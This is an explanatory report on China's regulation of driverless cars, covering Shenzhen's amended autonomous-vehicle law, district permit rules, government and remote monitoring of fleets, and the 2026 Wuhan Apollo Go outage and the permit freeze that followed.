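The amended Article 34 lets a Level 4 car operate without a driver, but only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate. The car must have manual controls unless it is of a special type or has a special use. Under Article 35, Level 4 cars must also carry out a minimal-risk response when they fail or reach a situation unsuited to automated driving. For example, they may switch on their hazard lights and stop where they do not obstruct traffic. The 2022 text required a minimal-risk response only of fully automated cars without a driver.

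In 2022, Article 17 let the city government choose districts with relatively good roadside infrastructure, open all their roads to tests and demonstration applications, and explore commercial pilots there. It now lets the government do the same across the whole city. The city government must write the rules for city-wide opening, while a district writes its own rules and sends them to the city for approval.

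Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) called the amendment the first major revision of the country's earliest local law on autonomous vehicles. Shenzhen may now allow driverless taxis across the city, but the law does not itself open any road to them. The city still has to issue rules, the police have to designate areas, and the transport department has to license the service.

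Article 14 is new and makes it easier to enlarge a fleet by directing departments to support batch testing of cars with the same model, architecture and driving system. Under the Shenzhen Municipal Transport Bureau's 2025 draft of the city's testing rules, testers would check at least 2% of the cars in a first application, and never fewer than one. For 50 identical cars that means one car, whereas Xiamen's draft would require five. Checking one car is enough to find a design fault that every car shares, but would probably miss a badly fitted sensor on only one of the 50.

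Under Article 56 of Shenzhen's rules, police impound the cars and fine the company 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for unauthorised road tests or demonstration applications. Beijing's fine for an unauthorised pilot is at most 100,000 yuan. Shenzhen's penalty for selling an unlisted model is much heavier, as officials confiscate the cars and impose a fine of three to five times their value.

### Shenzhen's permit stages

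The city's testing rules cover the stages before regular use. A revised version took effect on 1 June 2026, and its figures may differ from those in the 2025 draft.

Under the draft, a company would need 30,000 kilometres of automated road tests and demonstration applications before it could test with the driver's seat empty. After another 10,000 kilometres of driverless testing, it could begin driverless demonstration applications. Before each step, its cars would need a record free of traffic offences and of crashes for which their side bore the main responsibility. Each car would need its own safety officer. The company could start with at most ten passenger cars or 20 goods vehicles, and could ask for more after 1,000 driverless kilometres. The draft favours moving goods before passengers.

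It also sorts roads into four grades of complexity. A company would start on the simplest roads and move up after a review. The working group could move it back down if its cars performed badly. A draft technical guide from the same working group calls for measurable indicators that the city's supervision platform can collect automatically, so that these reviews would rely less on personal judgement.

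Shenzhen's trials were modest when the city began this revision in late 2024. By May 2024 it had opened 944 kilometres of test roads and approved tests or demonstration applications for 349 vehicles from 19 companies, according to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ to pilot 'vehicle-road-cloud integration' for smart cars* (2024). Five months later, Baidu alone had more driverless cars than that in Wuhan, even though Shenzhen had been the first city to legislate.

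### Pingshan's district rules

Some districts of Shenzhen add another layer of permission. Pingshan, in the east of the city, opened its district-wide scheme on 11 May 2026, two weeks before the vote on the amendment. The 2022 text had already provided for such schemes. A working group under the district's development and reform bureau reviews applications, assesses road risks and confirms commercial pilots. Detailed rules followed on 28 May.

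*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* sets out the main thresholds. For an ordinary commercial pilot, the company needs one of two records:

- 30,000 kilometres of demonstration applications or commercial pilots anywhere in China
- 10,000 kilometres of demonstration application in automated mode within Pingshan

Each car must also complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of demonstration application on the routes or in the areas where it will work.

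Before a company can test cars with no one in the driver's seat, it generally needs 15,000 kilometres of road tests in Pingshan with the same vehicle configuration. Up to five matching cars can combine their distances. The company must then complete 8,000 kilometres of driverless road tests before it starts a driverless demonstration application. Each car needs 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of driverless demonstration application before it can join a driverless commercial pilot.

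Pingshan therefore accepts experience from elsewhere as evidence that a company can run a service, but requires the company to drive its cars locally before removing the driver. This is sensible because a company's ability to maintain cars and handle customers changes little between cities, while its software may not have been used at Pingshan's junctions before.

Other districts organise their schemes differently. Longhua's draft rules for paid pilots would put the district's industry bureau in charge. Pingshan's scheme for small driverless vehicles includes street-cleaning vehicles, while neighbouring Longgang's excludes them. A robotaxi service that crosses district boundaries could therefore need several confirmations. The city's draft rules support districts recognising each other's test results, and city-wide opening under Article 17 could reduce the duplication further.

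### A Wuhan company applies in Shenzhen

A company that runs several hundred driverless robotaxis in Wuhan cannot use its Wuhan permit to offer the same service in Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, but it can reuse much of the evidence that supported the permit.

Article 13 of the regulation lets a company that has tested a car in another city apply to carry out the same activity in Shenzhen using its original papers and test records. The company must also submit a safety self-declaration for Shenzhen, which city officials must confirm before the police issue temporary plates. The 2022 text contained the same rule. In both versions, the rule applies to road tests and gives no automatic right to carry passengers.

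The table sets out how the company's evidence would fare. The entries on the city's testing rules follow the 2025 draft.

| Requirement | What carries over from Wuhan | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for road tests | Application papers and test records | Make a new declaration and obtain confirmation and plates |
| Standard tests of automated driving | Results for the same model and system | Pass extra tests on local traffic if officials ask |
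| City's 30,000 km before driverless tests | Probably the full distance, as the draft names no place | Prove a clean record over that distance |
| City's road grades | Experience that reviewers can consider | Start on the simplest roads |
| Pingshan's 30,000 km for a commercial pilot | Demonstration or commercial-pilot distance | Complete 240 hours or 1,000 km per car on the proposed routes |
| Pingshan's 15,000 km before the seat is empty | Nothing | Drive the full distance in Pingshan |
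| Paid transport | Evidence of experience at most | Obtain a business permit and a certificate for each car |

Five cars each covering 200 kilometres a day could finish the local driving in 28 days. Pingshan's 15,000 kilometres would take 15 days, the 8,000 driverless kilometres another eight if the cars could pool that distance too, and the final 1,000 kilometres per car another five. Under the city's draft, officials would have 20 working days to check a single declaration, so paperwork could easily take longer than the tests.

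Such a short trial can show whether the cars cope with Pingshan's ordinary streets. It shows little about serious crashes, since 15,000 kilometres without a crash only suggests a rate below about one per 5,000 kilometres. To assess rarer events, Shenzhen would have to rely on the far longer Wuhan record. That record is less useful the more the two services differ, for example if engineers changed the software for Shenzhen, or if the new routes had heavier rain or more electric bicycles.

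A company could also meet the distance rules despite a major outage, because the rules cover only traffic offences and crashes for which its cars were to blame. A failure that stopped many cars at once, as in Wuhan, might involve neither. Shenzhen's reviewers could consider such a failure under the draft's broader test of how the cars have performed, but they would have to ask for the records.

Recognition between cities may go further in future. Under the amendment, Shenzhen is to work towards shared standards and data with other cities in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Guangdong province's 2026 business plan promotes mutual recognition of licences as well as test results, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Wuhan is outside both the region and the province, so for now the Wuhan company would probably begin in Shenzhen with no more than ten driverless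 passenger cars. It could ask for more after 1,000 kilometres. If that is their combined distance, ten cars could cover it in half a day.

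## Monitoring cars on the road

A permit is based on how a company's cars have driven so far. Cities use four arrangements, all called monitoring, to learn how the cars drive after the permit is issued.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | How soon | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | The company's safety officer sees the road and the car's status | Within seconds, if the officer is watching | Advise, stop or take over the car |
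| Government platform | City officials, or a body working for them, receive driving data and some video | Continuously | Order corrections, or suspend or end a trial |
| On-board recorder | Investigators read data stored in the car | After a crash or fault | Work out the cause and who was responsible |
| Periodic report | Officials read the company's own account | Every three or six months in Shanghai | Ask questions, or refuse the next permit |

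Only live supervision is fast enough to prevent a crash. The platform can show officials patterns across a whole fleet that an officer watching one car would miss.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person helps the car decide what to do, but the driving system still steers, brakes and watches for other traffic. If a lorry blocks the lane, for example, the officer might confirm that the car may cross a solid line to get round it. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a network link.

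Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than remote assistance. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres a second, so it moves more than five metres before a command delayed by half a second arrives. In remote assistance, the same delay only makes the car wait a little longer.

Shanghai's consultation draft would require a car with no safety officer on board to accept guidance from the company's remote platform when its own system cannot continue. The car would also have to be able to receive emergency instructions from the traffic police.

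City rules do not use terms such as "remote driving" consistently. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, "remote driving" in Jiangmen means that an officer monitors the car and can step in, so a company with a remote-driving permit may rarely drive a car remotely.

Because the connection can fail, the car also needs a way to make itself safe. Jiangmen requires backup systems that can trigger a minimal-risk response if communication breaks down. Shenzhen's regulation includes remote assistance among the measures a car may use in its minimal-risk response, but a company that relied on remote assistance alone would have no protection against a network failure.

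Shanghai requires people to be sent to a stranded driverless test car within 15 minutes, down from two hours in the consultation draft. The deadline doesn't cover their arrival, so they may get there much later in heavy traffic.

### How many cars one officer may supervise

Shanghai requires, by default, one remote safety officer for each car that has no officer on board. Under Article 20 of the October 2026 measures, a company can apply to change the ratio, and the joint working group can approve up to three cars per officer. Jiangmen allows three from the start, subject to safeguards. Nationally, the Ministry of Transport's trial safety guide of December 2023 required at least one remote officer for every three driverless taxis. In January 2025, the ministry's research institute wrote an explanatory note for a voluntary industry standard on how remote officers in robotaxi trials should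 work.

The ratio of officers to cars largely determines whether robotaxis save labour. At one officer per car, a company with 400 cars on the road needs 400 officers on duty, as many as if each car had a driver. At one officer for every three cars, it needs 134.

Whether three cars are too many for one officer depends on how often the cars need help. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the cars' problems are unrelated. Two or more of the three cars would need help at once about 0.03% of the time, or some 17 seconds in a 16-hour day. On these assumptions, the risk looks small.

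The assumption that cars will need help at different times fails when they share a problem. Many cars can stop at once, as happened in Wuhan in March 2026, and an officer responsible for three may then have to help all three. The calculation also covers only cars that signal for help. An officer who is expected to notice mistakes the car has not detected must watch continuously, and cannot watch three cars as closely as one.

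### What the government receives

If a company's data stops reaching Shanghai's platform or becomes abnormal, the company must suspend the activity until it fixes the problem. The consultation draft would also require Level 4 cars to store data on board during an interruption so that evidence is not lost.

According to the *Development Report on Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026) by Shanghai's working group on testing and demonstration, cars on road tests send the platform driving data, video and the commands they receive from remote operators. Once the cars carry passengers or goods, the platform also tracks the remote operator's condition and the network delay, and checks that each car stays inside its permitted area. It issues warnings about abnormal vehicles, complex traffic situations and slow operation. In an emergency, the car should first make its own minimal-risk response, then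 the remote operator should take over, with support from the platform and staff on the ground.

The platform collects video when certain events trigger an upload, and otherwise takes frames at intervals. Software then searches the data for rule violations and signs of risk. The working group also converts each company's safety record into a credit score.

Officials act on this information mainly through the permit. Under the consultation draft, the working group could summon a company that failed to send the required data and tell it to correct the problem. If it refused or did too little, the group would have to suspend the company's activities. Deliberately hiding a crash or supplying false data would end the company's trial.

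The description comes from the officials who run the system and does not show how well the warnings work. A month after the report, the chairman of a company in Changning district called for a platform to track cars in real time and flag safety risks (Lu, 2026, *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*). He may have wanted a separate system for a pilot zone in his district, but his request at least suggests that the city's platform did not meet every local need.

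Since at least 2021, Beijing has required some test cars to send data to a cloud platform in real time. The requirement applied to cars on the first expressway sections the city opened for testing that year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Permits Self-Driving Vehicle Testing on Expressways* (2021).

Shenzhen's regulation extends the duty beyond trials to private cars in everyday use. A car must be connected to the platform when it is sold (Article 26) and before it can be registered (Article 28). The regulation lets officials decide which safety data the cars must upload.

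A city platform receives data only from cars in that city. If the same fault appeared once in each of Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen, officials in each city could mistake it for an isolated event. A planned mandatory national standard, number 20265058-Q-339, would connect cars, company platforms and a national supervision platform. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists the standard's subjects as registration, data formats, safety event reporting and tests for all of these. The standard would also cover cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which far outnumber robotaxis.

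The standard is still being drafted. Officials assigned the project on 30 September 2026 with an 18-month schedule, which would run to the end of March 2028. Earlier that month Guo Shougang, who heads the responsible department at MIIT, said the ministry would also press ahead with a safety-management platform for the industry.

### Recorders and company reports

The national recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets mandatory requirements for storing data about automated driving, both during operation and around particular events. An older standard covers the event data recorder, which captures the physical details of a crash, such as a sudden change in speed. Investigators need both kinds of data because they cannot determine from the speed at impact whether the system or a person was driving.

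Shenzhen adds its own minimum. Under Article 37, a car must keep at least the 90 seconds of data before a crash or fault, including its position, operating state, driving mode, and video from inside and outside. The car must store this data for at least 30 days, so it may be gone if someone complains after five weeks. After a crash involving a driverless car, the owner or manager must also preserve the record, and courts can order companies to produce such data.

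After a serious crash in Shanghai, the company must halt the activity, report to the working group within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days. Article 25 applies these requirements to crashes that set off an airbag or certain other protective devices, injure or kill someone, or have a major social impact. In Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, a company running small driverless vehicles submits its analysis only after the police have decided who was responsible. Shanghai's deadline lets officials act sooner, though with less certainty about the cause.

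Routine reports are slower, and the company writes them itself, so they are most useful when officials can compare them with data from the platform. From 1 January 2027, MIIT will require quarterly assessments from manufacturers that obtain approval for new technology under its special procedure, which is for vehicles that do not fit existing national standards. Manufacturers will also have to monitor the vehicles in use and warn users of the vehicles' limits and risks. The approval will normally last no more than three years.

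### When the software changes

A company can replace the driving software across its fleet remotely. A permit granted for one version may then cover a later version that has driven few or no kilometres on public roads.

The national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, covers the manufacturer's system for managing updates and sets requirements and tests for the vehicle, including for over-the-air updates. Under a January 2026 amendment, it applies to vehicle types newly submitted for approval from 1 July 2026. Many test cars are never submitted for that approval, so cities have to control their updates through the permit. Shanghai's working group reported drawing on the standard for its own supervision.

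A sound update process makes obvious mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong car model, less likely, but it can't show that a particular software version drives safely.

In Shenzhen, Article 32 requires the manufacturer of a model in the city's catalogue to file any update to the driving system or other safety equipment with the industry bureau. The article doesn't mention a test or require the manufacturer to wait for a reply. Officials could use the filing to ask questions, but the article gives them less control than officials have in Shanghai, where every software update during demonstration operation needs official approval. Under Shanghai's consultation draft, a technical body would also inspect and drive the car before the working group considered a major change.

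In a 2025 notice cited in Hangzhou's autonomous vehicle rules from the same year, MIIT and the national market regulator also strengthened their management of product approval, recalls and online software updates.

Platform data could make updates safer if each record included the software version. In a hypothetical case, cars running the old version request remote help once every 1,000 kilometres, and the company first installs the new version in ten cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day. Over five days, the ten cars would drive 10,000 kilometres and make about ten requests if nothing had changed. If they needed help twice as often with the new version, they would make about 20 requests, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Officials could then stop the release before it reached the other cars.

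This works only for frequent problems. A fault that causes one serious crash in ten million kilometres would almost certainly not appear in those five days, so engineers would have to look for it in simulation and on the track.

### A near miss that leaves no record

Suppose a driverless taxi in Pudong turns right at night and passes within half a metre of a cyclist, who swerves but stays upright. The car never detects the cyclist and does not brake. Nobody calls the police, and nothing triggers the recorder. The incident could still be the only warning of a fault that later kills someone.

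The remote officer might see it, unless the officer is monitoring three cars and looking at another. But Article 25 would not require a report, because there was no crash.

The platform has a better chance of capturing near misses. Shanghai's consultation draft lists "collision risk" among the events for which companies must upload raw data, including views from several of the car's sensors and a record of its movement and controls. If the final measures kept that category, officials could study a near miss in as much detail as a crash.

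But the system first has to recognise the risk. If the car had detected the cyclist late and braked hard, its motion sensors would have registered it, and a simple rule could require an upload after any sharp braking. Here the car did not brake sharply, and the software that should have flagged the cyclist had failed to detect them. The frames that Shanghai's platform takes at intervals might help. If it took one every ten seconds and the cyclist was in view for two, it would have a one-in-five chance of capturing them, and a person or a program would still have to spot the problem in the picture.

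Shenzhen's 90-second rule would probably not help, because it applies to crashes and faults, and the car's system had registered neither. Whether the city's platform received anything would depend on how officials had defined safety data. Those drafting the national standard must make the same choice. If they limit "safety events" to crashes and failures that the car itself detects, a national platform will not receive a record of this cyclist either.

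The cyclist could complain, but would need to identify the car, and the company would need to have kept the video. A more dependable check would use evidence from outside the driving system, such as roadside cameras or a random sample of video that independent reviewers watch. Shenzhen already accepts roadside records as important evidence of who was responsible for a crash. Officials could use the same equipment to look for near misses on the roads that have it.

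### What outsiders can check

Shanghai's working group publishes an annual account of the city's trials. By the end of 2025, it had issued permits to 41 companies for 932 vehicles. These vehicles had driven more than 34.55 million kilometres in about 1.88 million hours. The average speed was about 18 kilometres an hour, so the hours probably include a lot of slow traffic or waiting. Vehicles with permits for demonstration operation had completed about 556,000 orders.

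The report gives no citywide total for crashes or interventions, but it states that one automated bus line ran 45,000 kilometres without a crash. By the calculation used earlier for test mileage, that suggests a rate below about one crash per 15,000 kilometres, which would still allow several crashes a year on a busy line.

The official figures quoted earlier for Beijing, Wuhan and Shenzhen also count permits, cars, roads and kilometres but not crashes, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from them. Those cities may publish crash data elsewhere.

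National figures also don't show how often the cars crash. At a conference in October 2026, a vice-minister at MIIT said that test vehicles had driven more than 220 million kilometres and that 57,000 kilometres of road were open for tests and demonstrations. A vice-minister of transport put the length of test roads in use at more than 30,000 kilometres. The two ministries may count different roads.

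To judge a company's safety record, outsiders would need to know how many crashes its cars have had and how far they have driven, separated by software version and by whether a safety officer was on board. It would also be useful to know how often remote staff had to help, since a car can avoid crashes by stopping often and waiting for a person. Without records of the platform's warnings and how officials responded, outsiders cannot tell whether government monitoring has prevented any harm.

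Shenzhen's regulation requires the city to publish its catalogue of approved models and the roads, areas and times it has opened for trials, but does not require anyone to publish data on crashes or interventions. Article 49 lets companies obtain anonymised data on traffic offences and crashes involving their own products, if the police agree, but gives researchers and passengers no such access.

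There are good reasons to restrict the raw data. Video shows faces and number plates, and since October 2026 Shanghai has required cars' geographic data to comply with surveying and mapping law. Shenzhen bars companies from sending vehicle data abroad without approval. A city could still publish a table of each company's crashes and kilometres driven. Companies could fairly object that the one with the strictest definition of a crash would look the worst. The planned national standard could resolve much of that problem by making all companies report the same events in the same way.

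## The 2026 Wuhan outage and the freeze on permits

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis, possibly more, from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, some of them in the fast lanes of elevated expressways. Police reported no injuries. Apollo Go stopped taking orders in the city the next day, and in late April unnamed sources told Bloomberg that regulators had halted new permits for Level 4 cars nationwide. Cities began issuing permits again in July. In late November Apollo Go was still preparing to restart its commercial service in Wuhan, and neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have publicly explained what went wrong.

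### The evening of 31 March

At 8:57 pm, police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking the road, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police, transport officials and company staff went to the scene. According to police, the public raised the alarm. A monitoring platform may also have alerted another department, but no such alert has become public.

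Early on 1 April the police published a preliminary finding that a system failure had stopped the cars. They wrote that passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt and the cause was still under investigation, according to Reuters. A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. The officer added that the doors could open but some passengers hesitated to leave. Witnesses described cars stopped in the middle of elevated roads with hazard lights flashing, TechNode reported in *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

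Passengers' accounts of the emergency service differ. One told Red Star News that the car turned a corner and stopped, and that a message on the screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes, nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered in well under half a minute, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally. Consumer Daily (2026) repeated this account and also reported that the service later resumed.

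Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times and the system hung up each time, according to the news site ifeng Tech (2026). This passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and rescue staff were slow to come. Both accounts may be true, because a call centre can answer the first few callers immediately and leave the rest waiting when people in 100 cars all need help.

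One of the company's customer service agents denied knowing of a widespread fault and could look into a case only with the car's number, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Internet Info Agency wrote that passengers said the app still showed their trips as normal. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some passengers waited for up to two hours.

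Police reported no injuries, but two sources reported crashes. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes online videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis. Internet Info Agency also reported rear-end collisions on the Third Ring expressway. Neither source gave an official count.

### The missing explanation

"System failure" could mean a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's cloud service or in the network between them. Most unofficial accounts point to the network or the cloud. Apollo Go's agents told local media about "network abnormalities", according to EVMagz, and unnamed experts cited by Internet Info Agency thought a broken communication link was the likely cause. Shuzhi Yanjiushe (2026), a commentary account on ifeng, stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had stopped because they lost contact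 with the cloud.

A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped within a short time. But the accounts may all be based on the same few remarks by customer service, so their agreement is weak evidence.

An industry insider told The Paper that the cars had probably run a safety self-check and stopped as a precaution, Consumer Daily reported. If so, the minimal-risk response may have worked as the engineers intended, and the fault lay in whatever triggered it. The opposing view is that a driverless car should be able to get out of a fast lane even after losing its connection. A company that held the first view would make its network more reliable, while one that held the second would change what the car does without a network.

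On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that an investigation had begun and that the authorities would publish its findings and Baidu's corrective measures. There is no public sign that they have. As of July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause of the outage in any detail, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, which reprints a Bloomberg report. Consumer Daily reported the same a few weeks later, after cars had returned to some districts. Huxiu's *Can Wuhan's Robotaxi Model Go National?* (2026), published on 27 November, still gives no cause.

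Regulators may have shared the findings privately with other cities and companies. If not, Pony.ai or an official in Shenzhen has no way to check whether another fleet has the same weakness.

Similar but smaller failures had already happened in Wuhan. In July 2024 several Apollo Go cars stalled in the street and caused a traffic jam, and in August a map fault led the company to suspend service, according to Consumer Daily. Such incidents show that a fault can affect more than one car, but they are easy to overlook in a permit system that counts crashes and traffic offences.

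### From suspension to partial return

The evidence for the events that followed ranges from official replies to posts on social media.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Cars stop across Wuhan | Police; a traffic officer gave the number |
| 1 April | Apollo Go stops taking orders across the city | Company's customer service |
| April | Ministries tell local authorities to inspect their trials | Reuters; Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
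| 29 April | News of the freeze on new Level 4 permits | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Late June | National review ends | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| July | Permits resume gradually in some cities | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Early August | Passengers can book rides in parts of Wuhan | Residents and news sites |
| November | Apollo Go is on road tests ahead of a phased commercial return | Wuhan officials, in reply to a resident |

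In early July, residents began posting videos of Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets, some with safety drivers, The Star reported. On 9 July most of the fleet was still under covers in remote car parks, according to Shuzhi Yanjiushe. By 3 August people could call a car in the Economic and Technological Development Zone and in Caidian and Hanyang districts. Consumer Daily reported that users in the development zone completed trips, while in Caidian the app accepted orders but no car came for a long time.

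News sites described this as a resumption, but Wuhan officials were more cautious in their latest statement. Around the time of Baidu's quarterly results on 16 November, they told a resident that Apollo Go was testing on roads in the development zone to prepare for a return to commercial pilot operation in batches. Huxiu, which reported the reply, also wrote that some areas had gradually resumed service. The rides in August may have been trial rides, or the company may have cut the service back again. Either way, the commercial service had not fully returned almost eight months after the outage.

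If officials used "road tests" in its formal sense, Baidu has gone back to the first public-road stage in a city where it once ran hundreds of driverless taxis. That would be a severe demotion, but it would make sense if engineers have changed how the cars respond to a lost connection, because the earlier mileage would be little evidence of how well the new response works.

Baidu has continued to expand Apollo Go elsewhere. Huxiu reported that by October the service had reached 30 cities worldwide and that fully driverless orders in Shenzhen had grown by about 170% in one quarter. Baidu did not mention Wuhan when it described the service's progress in its quarterly results.

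On 18 August Baidu also updated the risk notice in its booking app, according to Consumer Daily. The notice describes the technology as still in testing and lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by booking. It is unclear whether the notice would limit Baidu's liability.

### What the freeze covered

Earlier in April, three agencies including MIIT called a meeting with officials from cities that had robotaxis or autonomous-driving pilots, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, another Bloomberg reprint. The agencies told local governments to review their trials fully and strengthen monitoring. Reuters reported the same instruction without relying on Bloomberg's sources, so the order to review trials is better established than the freeze.

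Bloomberg reported the freeze based on anonymous sources. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the three ministries did not answer requests for comment. Later events are consistent with a freeze. Huxiu, citing the business magazine Caixin, reported that several companies expanded more slowly after regulators ordered the inspections. One of the first permits after the review went to Momenta, a self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen.

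According to Bloomberg's sources, a company could not add robotaxis to its fleet, start a new test project or enter another city. It could keep running the cars it already had. Pony.ai told reporters that its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were operating normally, and WeRide, another robotaxi company, gave a similar answer. Pony.ai also continued its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou. A company can hire staff and map streets before it has a permit, so the freeze may have delayed some launches by less time than it lasted.

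The exact length of the freeze is uncertain. It began between the outage and 29 April and eased in July, so it lasted roughly two to four months. There is no public sign of a written order or of published conditions for lifting it. Companies therefore had no public way of knowing what would end the freeze, whereas Beijing's 2020 rules had specified how many kilometres a company had to drive before its next permit.

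Lawmaking went on in the meantime, and Shenzhen passed its amendment on Level 4 cars in May.

A freeze makes most sense if officials suspect that several companies share a weakness and need time to check. It stops the number of exposed cars from growing but does nothing about those already on the road. If Pony.ai's fleet had had the same fault as Baidu's, it could have stalled on any evening in May. A freeze also hurts newcomers more than established companies, which can keep earning fares. A newcomer without a permit has to wait, even if its cars never depend on a cloud connection.

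### The freeze of late 2024

Regulators had stopped issuing permits once before because of Apollo Go. In 2024 people in Wuhan protested against its robotaxis because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. To calm the public, regulators froze approvals late that year for several months and resumed them in early 2025, The Star reported.

The two freezes had similar effects but very different causes. A company can respond to a safety review by fixing its software or hiring more rescue staff, but software changes would do little to reassure taxi drivers about their work. The 2024 freeze suggests that officials also use permits to control how fast a technology disrupts people's work, and that a pause in permits is not by itself evidence of a safety problem.

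Legislation also continued during the earlier freeze, when the Wuhan and Beijing regulations received final approval. In both cases, officials seem to have slowed the industry temporarily without changing the long-term policy of supporting it.

### Stopping an operator, freezing permits and recalling a product

After an incident, officials can stop the company responsible, stop new permits for everyone, or have a manufacturer correct a defective product. In Wuhan they stopped the company and reportedly froze new permits, but there is no public sign that they had a manufacturer correct a product.

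Suspending one operator removes the immediate danger without affecting other companies. It is unclear who suspended Apollo Go in Wuhan. Its customer service confirmed the halt on 1 April, and Bloomberg's sources later said the service was suspended while local authorities investigated. Baidu may have halted the service first, and the city may then have made the halt compulsory.

A more serious collision also led to a suspension in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province, where the mobility company Hello began trial robotaxi rides in August 2025. Consumer Daily reported that one of Hello's cars hit something in November and did not stop at once, and that in December a car dragged a pedestrian underneath it. The service then stopped, and a worker on the city's public hotline could not say when it would resume. No nationwide permit freeze is known to have followed. The Wuhan outage, which injured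 no one, thus appears to have had wider consequences, perhaps because it involved the country's largest operator and could have happened to any large fleet.

A recall applies to a product rather than an operator. If three taxi companies used the same defective driving system, stopping one company would leave the other two still using it, while a recall would cover all three. The remedy could be a software update that takes minutes to install. But someone has to identify the defect first, so a recall is of little use in the first days after an outage whose cause is unknown. It may also miss the problem if the fault is in a company's cloud service and the cars themselves meet every standard.

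Officials can also narrow the conditions under which driverless cars may drive. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction, but let the company keep running its city services, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

### One fault, a hundred cars

A correlated failure happens when one shared fault stops many cars at once. Ordinary breakdowns are mostly independent, since a flat tyre on one car does not make one on another more likely.

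The difference matters a great deal for planning. Suppose a company runs 400 cars, about the size of Wuhan's fleet in October 2024, and each has an illustrative one in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any hour. If the breakdowns are independent, the company can expect 0.4 an hour, and five or more in the same hour about once in two years of continuous service. A hundred in one hour would never happen in practice, and keeping 15 rescue crews would seem excessive.

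Now suppose every car also needs the same cloud service to keep driving. The chance that 100 cars stop together is then at least the chance that the service fails while 100 cars are on the road, however reliable each car is on its own.

Test mileage is poor evidence about this kind of failure. Evidence about rare crashes builds up faster with a larger fleet because each car adds its own kilometres, but a day of running the shared service counts as one day of testing however many cars use it. If the service has run for 500 days without an outage, the calculation used earlier for crashes gives an upper bound of 3/500 outages a day, or about one every 167 days. The bound is the same for ten cars as for 1,000, although an outage is worse in the larger fleet.

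Waymo's cars had a comparable failure in San Francisco in December 2025, but the shared cause came from outside the company. A power cut disabled traffic lights, and cars from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocked roads and obstructed emergency vehicles, Gioino reported. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained that police officers and other responders had become "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo later changed its software.

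### Why stopping can make things worse

If a single car cannot continue, stopping is usually the safest choice, because other drivers can go round it, a remote officer can attend to it, and a crew can drive straight there. All three responses depend on most other cars still working.

Suppose 100 cars stop at once, the company has 15 crews, and each crew needs 20 minutes per car, including travel. These numbers are illustrative, not Baidu's. The crews clear 15 cars every 20 minutes, so ten cars are still stopped after two hours, and the passengers in them wait 140 minutes in total.

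The average wait is 77 minutes, almost four times as long as for one broken-down car. Together, the hundred cars block the road for 7,700 car-minutes, 385 times the 20 car-minutes for a single car. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the crews have to drive through the traffic jam that the cars have caused. If that doubled the time per car, the last passengers would wait four hours and 40 minutes.

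More crews help, but keeping them for a rare event is expensive. Clearing all 100 cars within an hour would take 34 crews. Remote staff may be able to restart some cars sooner, but not if the connection has failed.

Engineers can also limit how many cars a single fault can stop. If half the fleet used a separate cloud service, one failure would stop 50 cars, and 15 crews would clear them in 80 minutes. Outages would be twice as common, since either service could fail. But each would cause 2,200 car-minutes of obstruction, so two would cause 4,400, about 43% less than one outage of the whole fleet. This works only if the two services are independent, since a bad software update sent to both would still stop every car.

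A car that can reach a safe place without outside help would be better still. A hundred robotaxis parked on the hard shoulder would still strand their passengers, but they would block far less traffic and be much less likely to cause rear-end collisions. According to Shuzhi Yanjiushe, a draft of the national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, completed in June, requires the car to respond sensibly on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Beijing Youth Daily (2026) reported that the final standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027 and sets out when and how a car must make a minimal-risk response. MIIT had begun consulting on the standard in February, before the outage.

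### Shanghai's rescue and suspension rules

Shanghai's measures of October 2026 cover both stranded cars and decisions to stop a trial. Article 15 sets a 15-minute deadline for sending staff to a stranded driverless car and requires the car to make a minimal-risk response, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

There is no evidence that the Wuhan outage led to these rules. Shanghai needed to decide what would replace its 2021 implementing measures. The final rules set a much shorter deadline than the consultation draft did, but officials have not publicly linked the change to Wuhan.

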